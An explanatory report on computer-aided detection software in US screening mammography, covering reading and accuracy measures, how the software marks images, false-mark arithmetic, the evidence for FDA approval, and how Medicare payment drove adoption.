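# Computer-aided detection in screening mammography and its added recall and reading costs

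## How screening mammograms are read and how the reading is measured

A screening mammogram is a set of breast X-rays taken of a woman who has no symptoms of breast cancer. Women have them at regular intervals so that radiologists can find cancers while they are small. Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks possible cancers on a mammogram for the radiologist to review. This report examines whether those marks led radiologists to find more cancers, and how much reading time, further testing and money they required. The systems it covers predate deep learning, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first of them in 1998.

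### From the images to the biopsy

The standard US examination has two views of each breast, according to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Saving Women's Lives* (2005), so the radiologist usually has four new images to read, plus older ones for comparison if the woman has been screened before. In the early 2000s most of these images were on X-ray film. CAD software needs a digital image, so staff had to scan each film first. Digital mammography, which records the image electronically, then replaced film. Since 2011 many US facilities have moved to tomosynthesis, which reconstructs the breast in thin slices. Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee (2023) report in *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* that 84% of screening facilities had the equipment in September 2022.

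The radiologist uses these images to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests, not to diagnose cancer. US radiologists record the decision on the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS) scale: 0 for "needs more imaging", 1 for negative, 2 for a benign finding, 3 for probably benign, 4 for suspicious and 5 for highly suggestive of cancer. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, counted a mammogram as positive if the radiologist gave it a 0, 4 or 5, or a 3 with advice to follow up immediately. US studies usually define it this way, though details vary. A positive mammogram therefore calls for more tests, and most women who get one do not have cancer.

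Recalled women first have additional mammographic views. Some also have an ultrasound scan, a needle biopsy or both, as in the British service described in *Breast screening mammograms* (Sever, Pietrosanu and colleagues, 2014). *Performance Benchmarks for Screening Mammography* (Rosenberg, Yankaskas and colleagues, 2006) pooled 2.58 million US screening examinations from 1996 to 2002. For every 1,000 examinations, radiologists recalled 98 women but recommended a biopsy for only about 15. Roughly a quarter of the biopsy recommendations led to a cancer diagnosis.

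In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, which is known as single reading. No US rule requires a second reader, and the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council found double reading less common there than in other countries. Double reading is usual in Europe. In Norway, for example, two radiologists independently score each breast from 1 to 5, and if either gives a 2 or more, a consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman.

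European programmes also recall fewer women. The median US radiologist in Rosenberg and colleagues' data recalled 9.7%, against a European guideline of less than 5%, and Sever and colleagues reported 4.8% for their British service. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council put US recall at about twice the British rate, though the two countries' cancer detection rates did not differ significantly. Double reading can't explain the whole difference in recall, because the countries also differ in how many mammograms a radiologist must read each year, how often women attend and the threat of malpractice suits. Whatever the cause, US radiologists were already recalling many women before CAD gave them more spots to consider.

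### Cancers that radiologists overlook and cancers they dismiss

Radiologists miss some cancers because they don't notice them, and others because they notice them but judge them harmless. Hovda, Tsuruda and colleagues (2020), in *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer*, call these errors misperception and misinterpretation. They studied 1,225 women whose cancers the Norwegian programme had found at screening, and reviewed each woman's mammogram from two years earlier. In 46% of cases, nothing was visible at the site of the later cancer. In 32%, there were minor or non-specific signs. In the remaining 22%, the review panel saw an obvious finding that it thought should have led to a recall, even though two radiologists had read every mammogram in the programme. However, the panel had the later images and knew where the cancer was, which makes earlier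 signs much easier to see.

CAD was built to help radiologists find cancers they would otherwise overlook. Its marks draw attention to specific spots on the mammogram, which can help a radiologist who has not looked there or has looked without noticing anything. A mark adds very little if the radiologist has already seen the spot and decided that it is benign. Kunio Doi of the University of Chicago, a pioneer of the technology, said in CancerNetwork's *Computer Technology Helps Radiologists Spot Overlooked Small Breast Cancers* that CAD can make up for some oversights but cannot find what is invisible on a mammogram.

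How much CAD could achieve thus depends on how many misses are oversights. In the best-known attempt to measure this, Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* summarises their results. In about 30% of the misses, the radiologist's gaze never landed on the nodule. In another 25%, it rested there for less than 600 milliseconds, which Kundel and Nodine took as a failure to recognise anything. In the other 45%, the radiologist looked for longer but still did not report the nodule. On that split, perfect CAD marks would address a little over half of the misses.

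*Are abnormalities missed in the PERFORMS self-assessment scheme* (Chen, Dong and Gale, 2014) analysed three rounds of a British test in which about 700 readers each judged 120 difficult mammogram cases. The readers missed 16% of the cancers, reporting 11.45% as normal and 4.12% as benign. A "normal" report is only a rough sign that the reader saw nothing of note, because someone who noticed a faint density and dismissed it at once might well record the same thing.

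The early case for CAD rested on cancers that were visible on mammograms taken before diagnosis. Birdwell, Ikeda and colleagues (2001), in *Mammographic characteristics of 115 missed cancers later detected with screening mammography*, ran a CAD program on earlier mammograms for which a majority of a blinded panel would have recalled the woman. The program marked 88 of the 115 cancers (77%). The study could not establish whether the original radiologists had overlooked those cancers or dismissed them, or whether they would have acted on the marks.

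### The measures, worked through on 1,000 women

Almost every result about CAD is a change in one of a few measures, all calculated from the same small table. The numbers below are invented but close to US practice in the early 2000s.

| | Cancer within a year | No cancer within a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled (positive mammogram) | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| Not recalled (negative mammogram) | 1 | 899 | 900 |
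| Total | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

For comparison, the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Sensitivity and Specificity for 4,032,556 Screening Mammography Examinations from 1996* (2007) works out at about 6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, 5 of them found, and 109 recalls. The measures are these:

- Recall rate is the share of screens that lead to a recall: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- Cancer detection rate is the number of cancers that screening finds per 1,000 mammograms: here, 4.
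- Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whose mammogram the radiologist read as positive: 4 of 5, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of women without cancer whose mammogram the radiologist read as negative: 899 of 995, or about 90%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of positive mammograms followed by a cancer diagnosis within a year: 4 of 100, or 4%.
- An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one is due: the 1 woman in the second row.

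"Cancer" in all of these includes ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, some of which would never become invasive cancer. DCIS made up 21.6% of the cancers in the data of Rosenberg and colleagues, so about one of the four cancers found in the table would be DCIS. It usually appears on a mammogram as a cluster of calcifications, which are tiny deposits of calcium. In the Norwegian review, 60% of the cancers that appeared as calcifications were DCIS, compared with 3% of those that appeared as masses. A tool that points out calcifications better than masses can therefore raise the detection rate mostly by adding DCIS, which benefits the women less than catching the same number of invasive cancers early.

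The one interval cancer in the table may not have been a reading error. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* includes a trial in which radiologists re-examined 208 interval cancers. They judged that 42% had left no sign on the screening mammogram and that 32% were occult, meaning that mammography did not show them even at diagnosis. The other 26% were visible cancers that the readers had missed. If the same proportions applied to the table, flawless reading would catch one more interval cancer in roughly 4,000 mammograms.

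The table leaves out a second group of missed cancers, such as a small cancer that a radiologist overlooks at one screen and finds at the next yearly screen. Because no diagnosis came in between, the first mammogram counts as a correct negative and the second as a correct positive. Birdwell and colleagues studied cancers of this kind. If CAD helped a radiologist find one of them at the earlier screen, the table would have 6 cancers with 5 found, and sensitivity would rise from 80% to 83%.

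### Why specificity moves more women than sensitivity

In the table, sensitivity is measured on the 5 women with cancer and specificity on the 995 without it. Raising sensitivity from 80% to 100%, which no technology has achieved, would find cancer in one more woman. Lowering specificity by one percentage point would send 10 more healthy women for further tests, and three points would send 30 more.

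With both changes, the radiologist finds all 5 cancers and recalls about 131 women. The positive predictive value falls from 4% to 3.8%, but that fall does not by itself show whether a change was worth making. That judgment requires weighing one more cancer found against 30 more women with a false alarm, and it depends on the kind of cancer and what the extra tests involve.

A radiologist who starts recalling every doubtful case will find more cancers but also recall more healthy women, without getting better at telling who has cancer and who doesn't. Researchers separate this caution from skill with the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the threshold for recall changes. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a reader rates a random cancer case as more suspicious than a random cancer-free case. An AUC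 of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

The table has 5 × 995 = 4,975 such pairs. If "recall" and "no recall" are the only ratings, the cancer case ranks higher in 4 × 899 = 3,596 pairs and the two cases tie in 1,283. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 0.85. A finer scale such as BI-RADS breaks many of the ties, which usually raises the AUC for a competent reader.

### Why studies of detection have to be so large

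Cancer is rare among screened women, which makes improvements in detection hard to see. A practice that reads 10,000 mammograms will find about 40 cancers, and chance alone can shift that number by a dozen in either direction. Lehman and colleagues describe a 20% gain in sensitivity as the most optimistic view of CAD. That gain would raise the detection rate in the table from 4.0 to 4.8 per 1,000. A study needs about 110,000 mammograms read with CAD and as many read without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% significance level. For a gain half that size, it needs about 410,000 of each.

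Changes in recall are easier to measure because recalls are 25 times as common as detected cancers. About 15,000 mammograms in each group are enough to detect a rise in the recall rate from 10% to 11%. A medium-sized study can therefore show convincingly that recalls rose without showing whether detection did. When such a study finds no significant change in the number of cancers detected, CAD may have had no effect on detection, or there may have been too few cancers to measure one.

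A clinic knows which women it recalled and which of them had cancer, but a woman with a negative mammogram may be diagnosed with cancer at another hospital. The clinic can't calculate sensitivity without counting such cases, however many mammograms it reads. Rosenberg and colleagues left sensitivity and specificity out of their benchmarks because most practices have no way to link their records to a cancer registry.

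The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a network of US mammography registries, makes that link by matching its records against regional tumour registries. It supplied the data for three of the main studies of CAD. The consortium began in 1994 to meet a mandate in the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium*. It grew to seven registries holding 7.5 million mammograms from 2 million women, according to the consortium's *About the BCSC*.

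The women resemble the US population fairly closely, and the facilities are ordinary community practices that take part voluntarily. Facilities chose whether to buy CAD rather than being randomly assigned to use it, which makes its effect hard to isolate because radiologists differ so much. Even after Rosenberg and colleagues excluded the highest and lowest 10%, individual recall rates ranged from 4.4% to 16.8%, and detection rates from 2.4 to 7.0 per 1,000. To separate CAD's effect from this variation, studies have to either adjust for differences between readers and patients or follow the same facilities and radiologists with and without the software.

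## How computer-aided detection marks a mammogram

CAD adds a few small symbols to a copy of the mammogram. *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* (Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues, 2008) reports that most programs of this generation worked in much the same way. They separated possible abnormalities from the background, measured the features of each one, classified it from those measurements and marked it if it scored above a set threshold.

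### From image to mark

The ImageChecker, made by R2 Technology of Los Altos, California, digitised films by scanning them with a laser beam, according to a talk paper from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 1998). In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues (2003) tested a rival system on films scanned at 43.5 micrometres per pixel. At that resolution, a standard 18 by 24 cm film becomes about 23 million pixels.

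The software then runs two searches, because calcifications and masses look different. Calcifications are bright specks, often well under a millimetre across. A typical program filters out gradual changes in brightness across the breast, keeps the small sharp peaks and groups those that lie close together, since a tight cluster is more worrying than a lone speck. Masses are larger and fainter, and they blend into normal tissue. To find them, the program looks for compact bright areas and for fine lines that radiate from a centre, which often indicate invasive cancer. Both searches keep far more candidates than the radiologist will see, because later steps can't recover a spot that the search missed.

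Next, the software measures features of each candidate. For a cluster, these include the number of specks, their spacing and how much their shapes vary. For a mass, they include its size, its contrast with the surrounding tissue and the sharpness of its edge. A classifier, which is a formula fitted to mammograms with known outcomes, combines the measurements into one score.

If the score passes the threshold, the radiologist sees a mark. The ImageChecker marked calcifications with a triangle, a mass with an asterisk and both together with a four-pointed star (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008, *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*). Later versions drew larger marks for higher scores. Without the difference in size, the mark on a spot that barely passed the threshold looks much like the mark on one that the software scored as highly suspicious.

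These methods suit calcifications better than masses because calcifications stand out from their background. Muralidhar and colleagues report that, of the 115 missed cancers Birdwell and colleagues studied, CAD marked 30 of the 35 that appeared as calcifications (86%) and 58 of the 80 that appeared as masses (73%). Architectural distortion, in which a cancer pulls the surrounding tissue out of its normal pattern without forming a clear lump, is even harder for CAD to detect.

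### How the threshold trades missed cancers for false marks

Lowering the threshold makes CAD mark more cancers and more normal tissue, without making the software better at telling them apart. Researchers show this trade-off on a variant of the ROC curve that plots the share of cancers marked against the number of false marks per image.

The figures below are invented, but the third row is close to the settings of real systems. They assume 5 cancers per 1,000 examinations.

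| Threshold | Share of cancers marked | False marks per 1,000 examinations | Added false marks per added cancer marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 60% | 500 | 170 |
| High | 75% | 1,200 | 930 |
| Medium | 85% | 2,500 | 2,600 |
| Low | 90% | 5,000 | 10,000 |

The software can mark the cancers that look least like normal tissue while making few false marks. Lowering its threshold catches more cancers, but the software marks more and more normal tissue for each one it adds. Manufacturers still chose fairly low thresholds because a radiologist can dismiss a false mark but gets no help with a cancer the software leaves unmarked.

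Gilbert and colleagues set the ImageChecker to mark about 85% of masses and 98% of calcifications. At those settings, it placed 1.5 false mass marks and 1.0 false calcification marks per four-film examination. Muralidhar and colleagues reviewed studies of other commercial settings and systems. In those studies, CAD marked 67% to 89% of masses with 0.40 to 0.74 false marks per image, or 1.6 to 3.0 per standard four-image examination.

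Such percentages depend heavily on which cancers the researchers test. When Gilbert and colleagues ran CAD on British mammograms from 1996, it correctly marked 94% of the cancers that radiologists had found at that screening. It marked only 17% of those that doctors diagnosed later, many of which probably hadn't been visible on the film. Ciatto and colleagues took visibility into account when they ran CAD on earlier mammograms from 31 women with interval cancers. CAD marked 10 of the 11 cancers that had been clearly visible, but only 5 of the 20 that had shown minimal signs. This favours CAD, since clear misses are the ones it could most plausibly prevent, though 11 cases are very few.

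A radiologist can learn almost nothing about whether a woman has cancer from the presence of a mark somewhere on her mammogram. In the British data, 65% of the women with a current or future cancer had at least one mark, as did 64% of the other women. Any useful information comes from where the mark is and what the radiologist sees there.

### Read first, then look at the marks

FDA approved CAD as a check for radiologists to use after finishing their own reading. The approval order in FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* (1998) gives CAD's purpose as "minimizing observational oversights". The radiologist reads the mammogram in the usual way, then switches on the marks, rechecks each marked area on the original images and decides whether it needs further tests.

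A radiologist may decide to recall a woman because of a mark, but must never cancel a planned recall because the software did not mark the suspicious spot. Ciatto and colleagues state this rule, and *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* repeats it for digital mammograms.

The rule is necessary because CAD leaves some cancers unmarked even when radiologists can see them. Batchelor (2006) reported in *Breast CAD put to the test in high-volume community practice* that CAD had failed to mark 34 of 341 cancers. Results from Ciatto and colleagues suggest that the absence of a mark can mislead radiologists. Nineteen radiologists read the same set of films twice, first without CAD and then, one to two weeks later, with it. For the 16 cancers that CAD had not marked, they reported a suspicion in 77 of 304 readings without CAD but in only 31 of 304 with it.

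To calculate CAD's effect, the researchers assumed that the radiologists had followed the rule, so they counted every recall from the first session as a recall in the second. Sensitivity calculated this way rose from 32% to 42%, but the method could not have shown a fall.

In the clinic, if radiologists follow the procedure exactly, CAD can only add recalls, so sensitivity can't fall and specificity can't rise. If a study finds lower sensitivity with CAD, radiologists may have dropped recalls for unmarked spots or read less carefully because they knew the marks were coming. The mammograms or readers may also have differed between the groups with and without CAD, or the result may be due to chance.

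### The evidence behind the 1998 approval

FDA approved the ImageChecker on 26 June 1998. The agency's radiology advisers had endorsed the system unanimously, according to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*. The manufacturer's studies covered more than 40,000 mammograms. FDA announced that the device had improved radiologists' detection from about 80 of every 100 cancers to almost 88.

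The figure of 88 looks like a projection, not a count of cancers that radiologists found with CAD. FDA estimated that of the 20 cancers missed in every 100, radiologists overlooked about half and judged the rest benign. R2's main study found that CAD marked 77% of missed cancers. Applying that share to the 10 overlooked cancers adds 7.7 to the 80 already found, for a total of 87.7. FDA did not publish this calculation in its announcement, but the result is close to 88. If FDA did reach the figure this way, it assumed that a radiologist would act on every correct mark.

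In *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography*, Burhenne and colleagues (2000) gathered 1,083 cases of cancer found by screening at 13 facilities and obtained the mammogram from the previous screening for 427 of them. In hindsight, the cancer was visible on 286 of those earlier mammograms (67%). Panels of radiologists who reviewed them blind judged that 115, or 27% of the 427, had warranted a recall. CAD marked the cancer in 89 of these 115 cases (77%).

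The researchers used the same numbers to estimate the sensitivity of ordinary reading. They added the 427 cancers that radiologists had found to the 115 that they had missed a screening earlier, which gives a sensitivity of 427 out of 542, or 79%. If radiologists had also acted on all 89 marks, sensitivity would have been 95%. The 95% is higher than FDA's 88% because it assumes that CAD would have led radiologists to act on every marked cancer, including any that the original radiologist had seen and dismissed.

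R2 said its system could lead to the early detection of up to 20,500 more cancers for every 100,000 that screening detected, according to AuntMinnie's *R2 Technology hits million mark* (2001). That is 20.5%, close to the 21% obtained by dividing 89 by 427. Radiologists did find all of these cancers at the next screening, so the potential benefit was an earlier diagnosis, by one or two years according to Ulissey's *Computer-aided detection in mammography*. A clinic that started using CAD might therefore see a jump in detected cancers in the first year and a smaller gain afterwards, once it had found the backlog.

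### Why a mark on a missed cancer is not yet a cancer found

The 89 marks measure how the software performed without a radiologist. Burhenne and colleagues knew where each cancer was and could check whether a mark lay on it. A radiologist in the clinic would have seen that mark among several others, without knowing that the woman had cancer, which is very unlikely for any one woman being screened.

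A separate part of the study measured recalls. Fourteen radiologists recalled 8.3% of women before their clinics installed CAD and 7.6% afterwards. The researchers concluded that CAD could have cut missed cancers by 77% "without an increase in the recall rate". They based this on the software's performance on one set of mammograms and the radiologists' behaviour on another. The recall rate would probably also have stayed steady if the radiologists had dismissed nearly all the marks, including those on cancers.

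For CAD to find an additional cancer, the cancer must be visible, the radiologist must have missed it, the software must mark it and the radiologist must then change the decision. Test sets like this one cover only the first three conditions. Gilbert and colleagues found that readers recalled 82% of the women whose cancers CAD had correctly marked. But radiologists had originally found 80 of those 119 cancers without CAD, so the figure is weak evidence of how readers respond to marks on missed cancers.

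Radiologists in a University of Chicago study dismissed 70% of correct CAD marks, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Imagers prove too hasty in dismissing breast CAD*. If they dismissed the same share of correct marks on the overlooked cancers in the FDA's figures, CAD would add 2.3 detections per 100 cancers instead of 7.7, and radiologists would find about 82 instead of 88.

### The arithmetic of false marks

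*Interpretation time for screening mammography* (Schwartz, Hillis and colleagues, 2020) provides the best count of marks in routine use. It covers the ImageChecker's marks on 1,832 digital screening examinations at a Texas cancer centre between 2011 and 2014, with the software on the manufacturer's default settings. The mean was 2.8 marks per examination and the median was 2. The software placed no marks on 22% of examinations and 17 marks on one examination.

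At that rate, CAD places about 2,800 marks on 1,000 examinations. About 5 of the 1,000 women have cancer. Even if it marked each cancer on both views of the breast, only about 10 of the marks would be correct, and more than 99% would be false. About 780 of the women would have at least one mark, whereas US radiologists recall about 100 in 1,000.

Radiologists therefore have to dismiss almost all CAD marks. In one study cited in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, they rejected 97.4% of the marks, which would leave about 73 of the 2,800. Muralidhar and colleagues argue that most false marks do no harm because radiologists can recognise and dismiss them quickly. That may be true of any single mark, but each one takes some time, and radiologists who are used to dismissing marks could also dismiss the few that matter.

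Lehman and colleagues considered an optimistic case in which CAD helps find 20% more cancers, or roughly one more per 1,000 women. They calculated that, at two to four marks per examination, the radiologist would have to discount 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find that additional cancer.

Another published estimate, of nearly 2,000 false marks for every true one, makes sense only if a true mark is one on a cancer that the radiologist would otherwise have missed. Its wording suggests a mark on any cancer, but that would give a much lower ratio. If CAD correctly marks 4 cancers in 1,000 examinations, there would be about 700 false marks for each marked cancer at 2.8 marks per examination, and about 1,000 at 4 marks per examination. For cancers that would otherwise have been missed, the estimate is at the low end of the range that Lehman and colleagues give.

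The table shows how much the ratio depends on what counts as a success. It assumes 2,800 false marks per 1,000 examinations and 4 cancers that radiologists would find without CAD.

| What counts as a success | Successes per 1,000 examinations | False marks for each success |
|---|---|---|
| CAD marks any cancer | 4 | 700 |
| Radiologist finds one more cancer, if CAD raises detection by 20% | 0.8 | 3,500 |
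| Radiologist finds one more cancer, if CAD raises detection by 10%, as FDA's figures imply | 0.4 | 7,000 |
| Radiologist finds one more cancer, if CAD could raise detection by 10% but radiologists dismiss 70% of the correct marks | 0.12 | 23,000 |

The first row describes the software, and the others describe its value to a radiologist. The radiologist has already found most of the cancers that CAD marks, so marking them changes nothing. A radiologist who reads 2,000 screening mammograms a year would see about 5,600 marks. In the best case, one or two of those marks would reveal a cancer that the radiologist had missed. With FDA's smaller gain, fewer than one a year would.

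Deep-learning software learns its own features from large collections of mammograms instead of using measurements that engineers chose. It can still produce many false marks. In *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Detection of Invasive Lobular Carcinoma*, from 2023, one such system averaged 3.9 false marks per mammogram and placed at least one on 88% of them. It marked 80% of the cancers overall, but only 55% of those that appeared as distortions, compared with all of those that appeared as calcifications. All 124 women in the study had invasive lobular carcinoma, a cancer that mammograms often show poorly, so the system's false-mark rate is not directly comparable with the 2.8 marks per examination in ordinary screening.

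## Medicare payment and the spread of CAD in the United States

Two years after the FDA approved the ImageChecker, CancerNetwork reported that only a handful of hospitals and mammography centres offered CAD on site. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over, did not yet pay extra for it. A California radiologist named Larry Chespak tried to sell it directly to women through a company called iMammogram.com. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *iMammogram.com offers follow-up CAD screening for $75* (2000), the company charged $75 on top of the mammogram's cost, and a supermarket chain handed out coupons for $25 off.

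Then Congress told Medicare to pay. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD on about three-quarters of Medicare's screening mammograms.

### The bills of 2000 and the radiologists' objection

Medicare's payment for CAD grew out of a dispute over digital mammography. Medicare's payment limit for a film screening mammogram was about to rise to $69.23, which many clinics considered far too low. A preliminary study of seven large institutions found that they would break even only if Medicare tripled its payment, according to AuntMinnie's *Higher digital reimbursements are no help for standard mammography*. Radiologists wanted more money for all mammograms, while the makers of digital equipment wanted a higher rate for digital ones.

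On 13 September 2000, Representatives Shaw and Kleczka introduced the equipment makers' preferred version, the *Medicare Access to Digital Mammography Act of 2000* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2000). It would have set the payment for a digital screening mammogram at $155, more than twice the limit for film. The House bill does not mention CAD, although the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging described it and its Senate companion as covering "new CAD technologies".

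Morgan Nields, the chief executive of Fischer Imaging, said that his company and GE Medical Systems backed the bills. GE already had a digital mammography system on the market, and Fischer was developing one. GE's spokesman declined to confirm the company's support, citing a policy of not discussing its lobbying, so the evidence for GE's role comes from a competitor. The Susan G. Komen Breast Cancer Foundation, a patient advocacy group, openly supported the legislation. Its policy director, Diane Balma, argued that digital mammography was already as good as film and had the potential to find lumps that film might miss.

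The American College of Radiology, the radiologists' professional body, opposed the plan. Its chairman, Harvey Neiman, wrote to the House objecting to tying screening payments to a technology that no independent study had shown to be better. He called the proposal a "last-minute special interest provision" that would take money from screening in general. The college also had a financial interest, since most of its members still used film and the bills offered them nothing, but its scientific complaint was accurate. Etta Pisano, then chief of breast imaging at the University of North Carolina, told AuntMinnie that digital mammography was known to be more expensive but not known to be better.

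Congress passed the higher payment for digital mammography anyway on 15 December 2000, in a large spending package in the last hours of its session. By then the measure also covered CAD. President Clinton signed it on 21 December, according to California Healthline's *Medical Industry Benefits from Labor-HHS Spending Bill*. The article summarises *Washington Post* reporting on how medical companies and professions had used the rush to win new Medicare money.

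Section 104 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Medicare, Medicaid, and SCHIP Benefits Improvement and Protection Act of 2000* (2000) added $15 to the payment limit for a screening mammogram if the clinic converted the film to a digital image and analysed it with software "to identify possible problem areas". The wording is generic, but the ImageChecker was the only such product with FDA approval for breast imaging at the time. The section also defines a "new technology" partly by a significant improvement in the performance of the test. It does not specify who should judge the improvement or on what evidence, and it grants CAD the $15 without further condition.

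### What Medicare paid, and from when

Published accounts date Medicare's payment for CAD variously to 2000, 2001 and 2002. Each date marks a different step.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2000 | The President signs the law |
| 1 April 2001 | Medicare begins paying up to $15 extra for CAD on film mammograms |
| 1 January 2002 | CAD gets its own add-on code and a fee of $17.74 |
| 1 March 2003 | The fee rises to $19.13 |
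| 1 January 2004 | A new code also covers mammograms taken digitally |
| 2015 | The fee is about $7 |
| After 2015 | The mammography codes absorb CAD, and the separate fee ends |

In 2001, there was no separate fee for CAD, and clinics billed the mammogram and the software together under one code, G0203. The Health Care Financing Administration's *Payment Revisions For Diagnostic and Screening Mammograms Performed With New Technologies* (2001) instructed Medicare's contractors to pay the lowest of three amounts: the clinic's actual charge, the local rate for a diagnostic mammogram of both breasts, or $84.23, which is the $69.23 limit plus $15. A diagnostic rate below $84.23 would therefore reduce the $15 added for CAD. AuntMinnie put the average diagnostic rate at about $81, which would have given a clinic roughly $12 extra for using CAD.

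The agency, renamed the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) later that year, then created a separate code for CAD. CMS's *Medicare Carriers Manual* (2001) lists it as 76085, an add-on that clinics could bill only with a screening mammogram. From January 2002, Medicare paid for it through the physician fee schedule, its general price list for doctors' services.

Each fee on that schedule has two parts. The professional part pays the radiologist for interpreting the images, which for CAD means rechecking the marked spots. The technical part pays for the equipment, supplies and staff. A hospital usually collects the technical part while the radiologist bills for the professional part, but a private practice that owns its equipment can collect both.

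AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003) gives the 2002 fee as $17.14, which appears to be a misprint for $17.74. The two parts it lists, $3.26 and $14.48, add up to $17.74, and only that total fits the 7.8% rise to $19.13 that it reports for 2003. Medicare's fee formula also supports $17.74. Medicare multiplies a service's relative value units, stated to two decimal places, by a fixed dollar amount, which for 2002 was $36.1992, according to the Federal Register (2001). At that rate, 0.09 units gives $3.26, 0.40 gives $14.48 and 0.49 gives $17.74, while no two-decimal number of units gives $17.14.

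Most of Medicare's payment for CAD covered the equipment. In 2003, the technical part of the fee was $15.82 and the professional part was $3.31, or 17% of the total. Under the temporary arrangement of 2001, the radiologist's share had been 32%, or $4.80 of a full $15 bonus. A radiologist employed by a hospital therefore gained little from each CAD reading, while the equipment's owner gained several times as much.

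The 2002 code described CAD as the "digitization of film radiographic images" followed by computer analysis. In January 2004, CMS replaced it with code 76083, which applied "with or without digitization", according to CMS's *HCPCS and Diagnosis Codes for Mammography Services*. This change became more important as clinics stopped using film.

By 2015, Medicare's fee for CAD had fallen to about $7, just over a third of its 2003 level. Many private insurers were still paying over $20, according to Lehman and colleagues, who estimated the national cost at more than $400 million a year.

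### How quickly CAD spread

No single source follows CAD from its approval to its peak. The available figures cover different groups of women, and some count different things.

Two studies of older women's Medicare records cover the early years. Joshua Fenton, a family physician and researcher at the University of California, Davis, led a 2010 study that linked Medicare claims to regional cancer registries. Its main result was that CAD use rose from 4.8% of screening mammograms in 2001 to 26.9% in 2003, according to Health Imaging's *AIM: Medicare coverage fuels mammo CAD usage*. The other study followed about 160,000 women from 2001 to 2006 and had a slightly lower starting figure of 3.6%, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

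Rao, Levin and colleagues (2010) counted every claim in Medicare's traditional fee-for-service programme in *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?*. Clinics billed for CAD on 2.26 million of 5.73 million screening mammograms in 2004, and on 4.31 million of 5.83 million in 2008. CAD claims grew by 91% over those four years while the number of mammograms grew by only 2%, so nearly all the growth in CAD claims came from clinics adding CAD to mammograms they would have done anyway.

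The last figure in the table comes from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, whose registries also include women too young for Medicare.

| Year | Share read with CAD | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 3.6% | Screening mammograms of Medicare women aged 67–89 | NEJM Journal Watch |
| 2001 | 4.8% | Screening mammograms of Medicare women aged 68–89 | Health Imaging |
| 2003 | 26.9% | The same group, aged 68–89 | Health Imaging |
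| 2004 | 39% | All fee-for-service Medicare screening mammograms | Rao and colleagues |
| 2006 | 60.5% | Screening mammograms of Medicare women aged 67–89 | NEJM Journal Watch |
| 2008 | 74% | All fee-for-service Medicare screening mammograms | Rao and colleagues |
| 2012 | 83% | Consortium screening mammograms that were both digital and read with CAD | Lehman and colleagues |

The 2012 figure leaves out film mammograms read with CAD, so total use in the consortium was at least 83%. The same exclusion explains why the consortium's figure for 2003 was only 5%, although Fenton's study found CAD on more than a quarter of Medicare screens that year. Most CAD in 2003 still ran on scanned film.

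Radiologists also used CAD on diagnostic mammograms, which are for women with symptoms or a history of breast disease. The share of these mammograms read with CAD rose from 20% in 2004 to 50% in 2008. The case for CAD is weaker here because the radiologist often already knows which part of the breast to examine.

### Whether the payment caused the spread

Fenton argued that Medicare payment drove the spread of CAD. CAD had been on the market since 1998 with little uptake, but Fenton said its use "skyrocketed" after Congress mandated coverage. Fenton told DOTmed News that a practice could recover the price of the equipment in about 5,000 mammograms, after which everything would be "money in the bank". At Medicare's 2003 fee for CAD, 5,000 mammograms would bring in about $96,000. A clinic screening 20 women a day would reach that number in a year, provided that other insurers paid about as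 much as Medicare.

Fenton and colleagues also tried to explain why Congress had acted on so little evidence. Manufacturers regarded Medicare coverage as critical to selling CAD and lobbied for it. Politicians knew that many women ranked breast cancer among their greatest health fears, and may not have wanted to seem to deny them an advance. Congress had also closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, so it had no independent body to assess the technology.

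The timing fits this argument but does not prove it. Payment began nationwide on the same day, so there were no similar clinics without it for comparison. At about the same time, in 2001, Freer and Ulissey published a favourable clinical study, which Lehman and colleagues cite among the sources for the most optimistic estimate of CAD's benefit. DOTmed News pointed out that growing awareness or better evidence could have persuaded radiologists to buy CAD, whatever Medicare paid.

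Digital mammography may also explain the spread of CAD. Scanning films took staff so long that it was unclear whether clinics made money from CAD, and digital equipment removed that step. *CAD adoption up after Medicare coverage decision* (Nafziger, 2010) reports that by 2010 customers were ordering CAD with more than 90% of the diagnostic workstations sold by Hologic, a leading manufacturer of mammography systems and CAD. A clinic replacing its film equipment could thus add CAD to a large order.

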